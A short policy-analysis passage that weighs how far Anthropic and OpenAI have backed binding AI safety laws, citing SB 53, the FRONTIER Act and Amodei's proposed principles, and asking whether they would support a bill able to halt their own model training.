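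AI developers have met parts of the test at different times. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, a specific bill that binds it, but the fines are small and the company already published a safety policy. OpenAI's partial support for the FRONTIER Act in September 2026 comes closer to meeting the test, since the bill would force independent audits on OpenAI and Congress is still undecided. Amodei's November principles would burden Anthropic more than either law, and the company has taken voluntary steps towards them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the 14-day wait could grow over time. But the principles are an outline with no bill attached, and the one federal text Anthropic is known to have circulated was much weaker.

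The new Congress could introduce the missing bill in 2027. If a committee included a power to halt training, Anthropic and OpenAI would each have to decide whether to support a specific bill that could stop their own next model.
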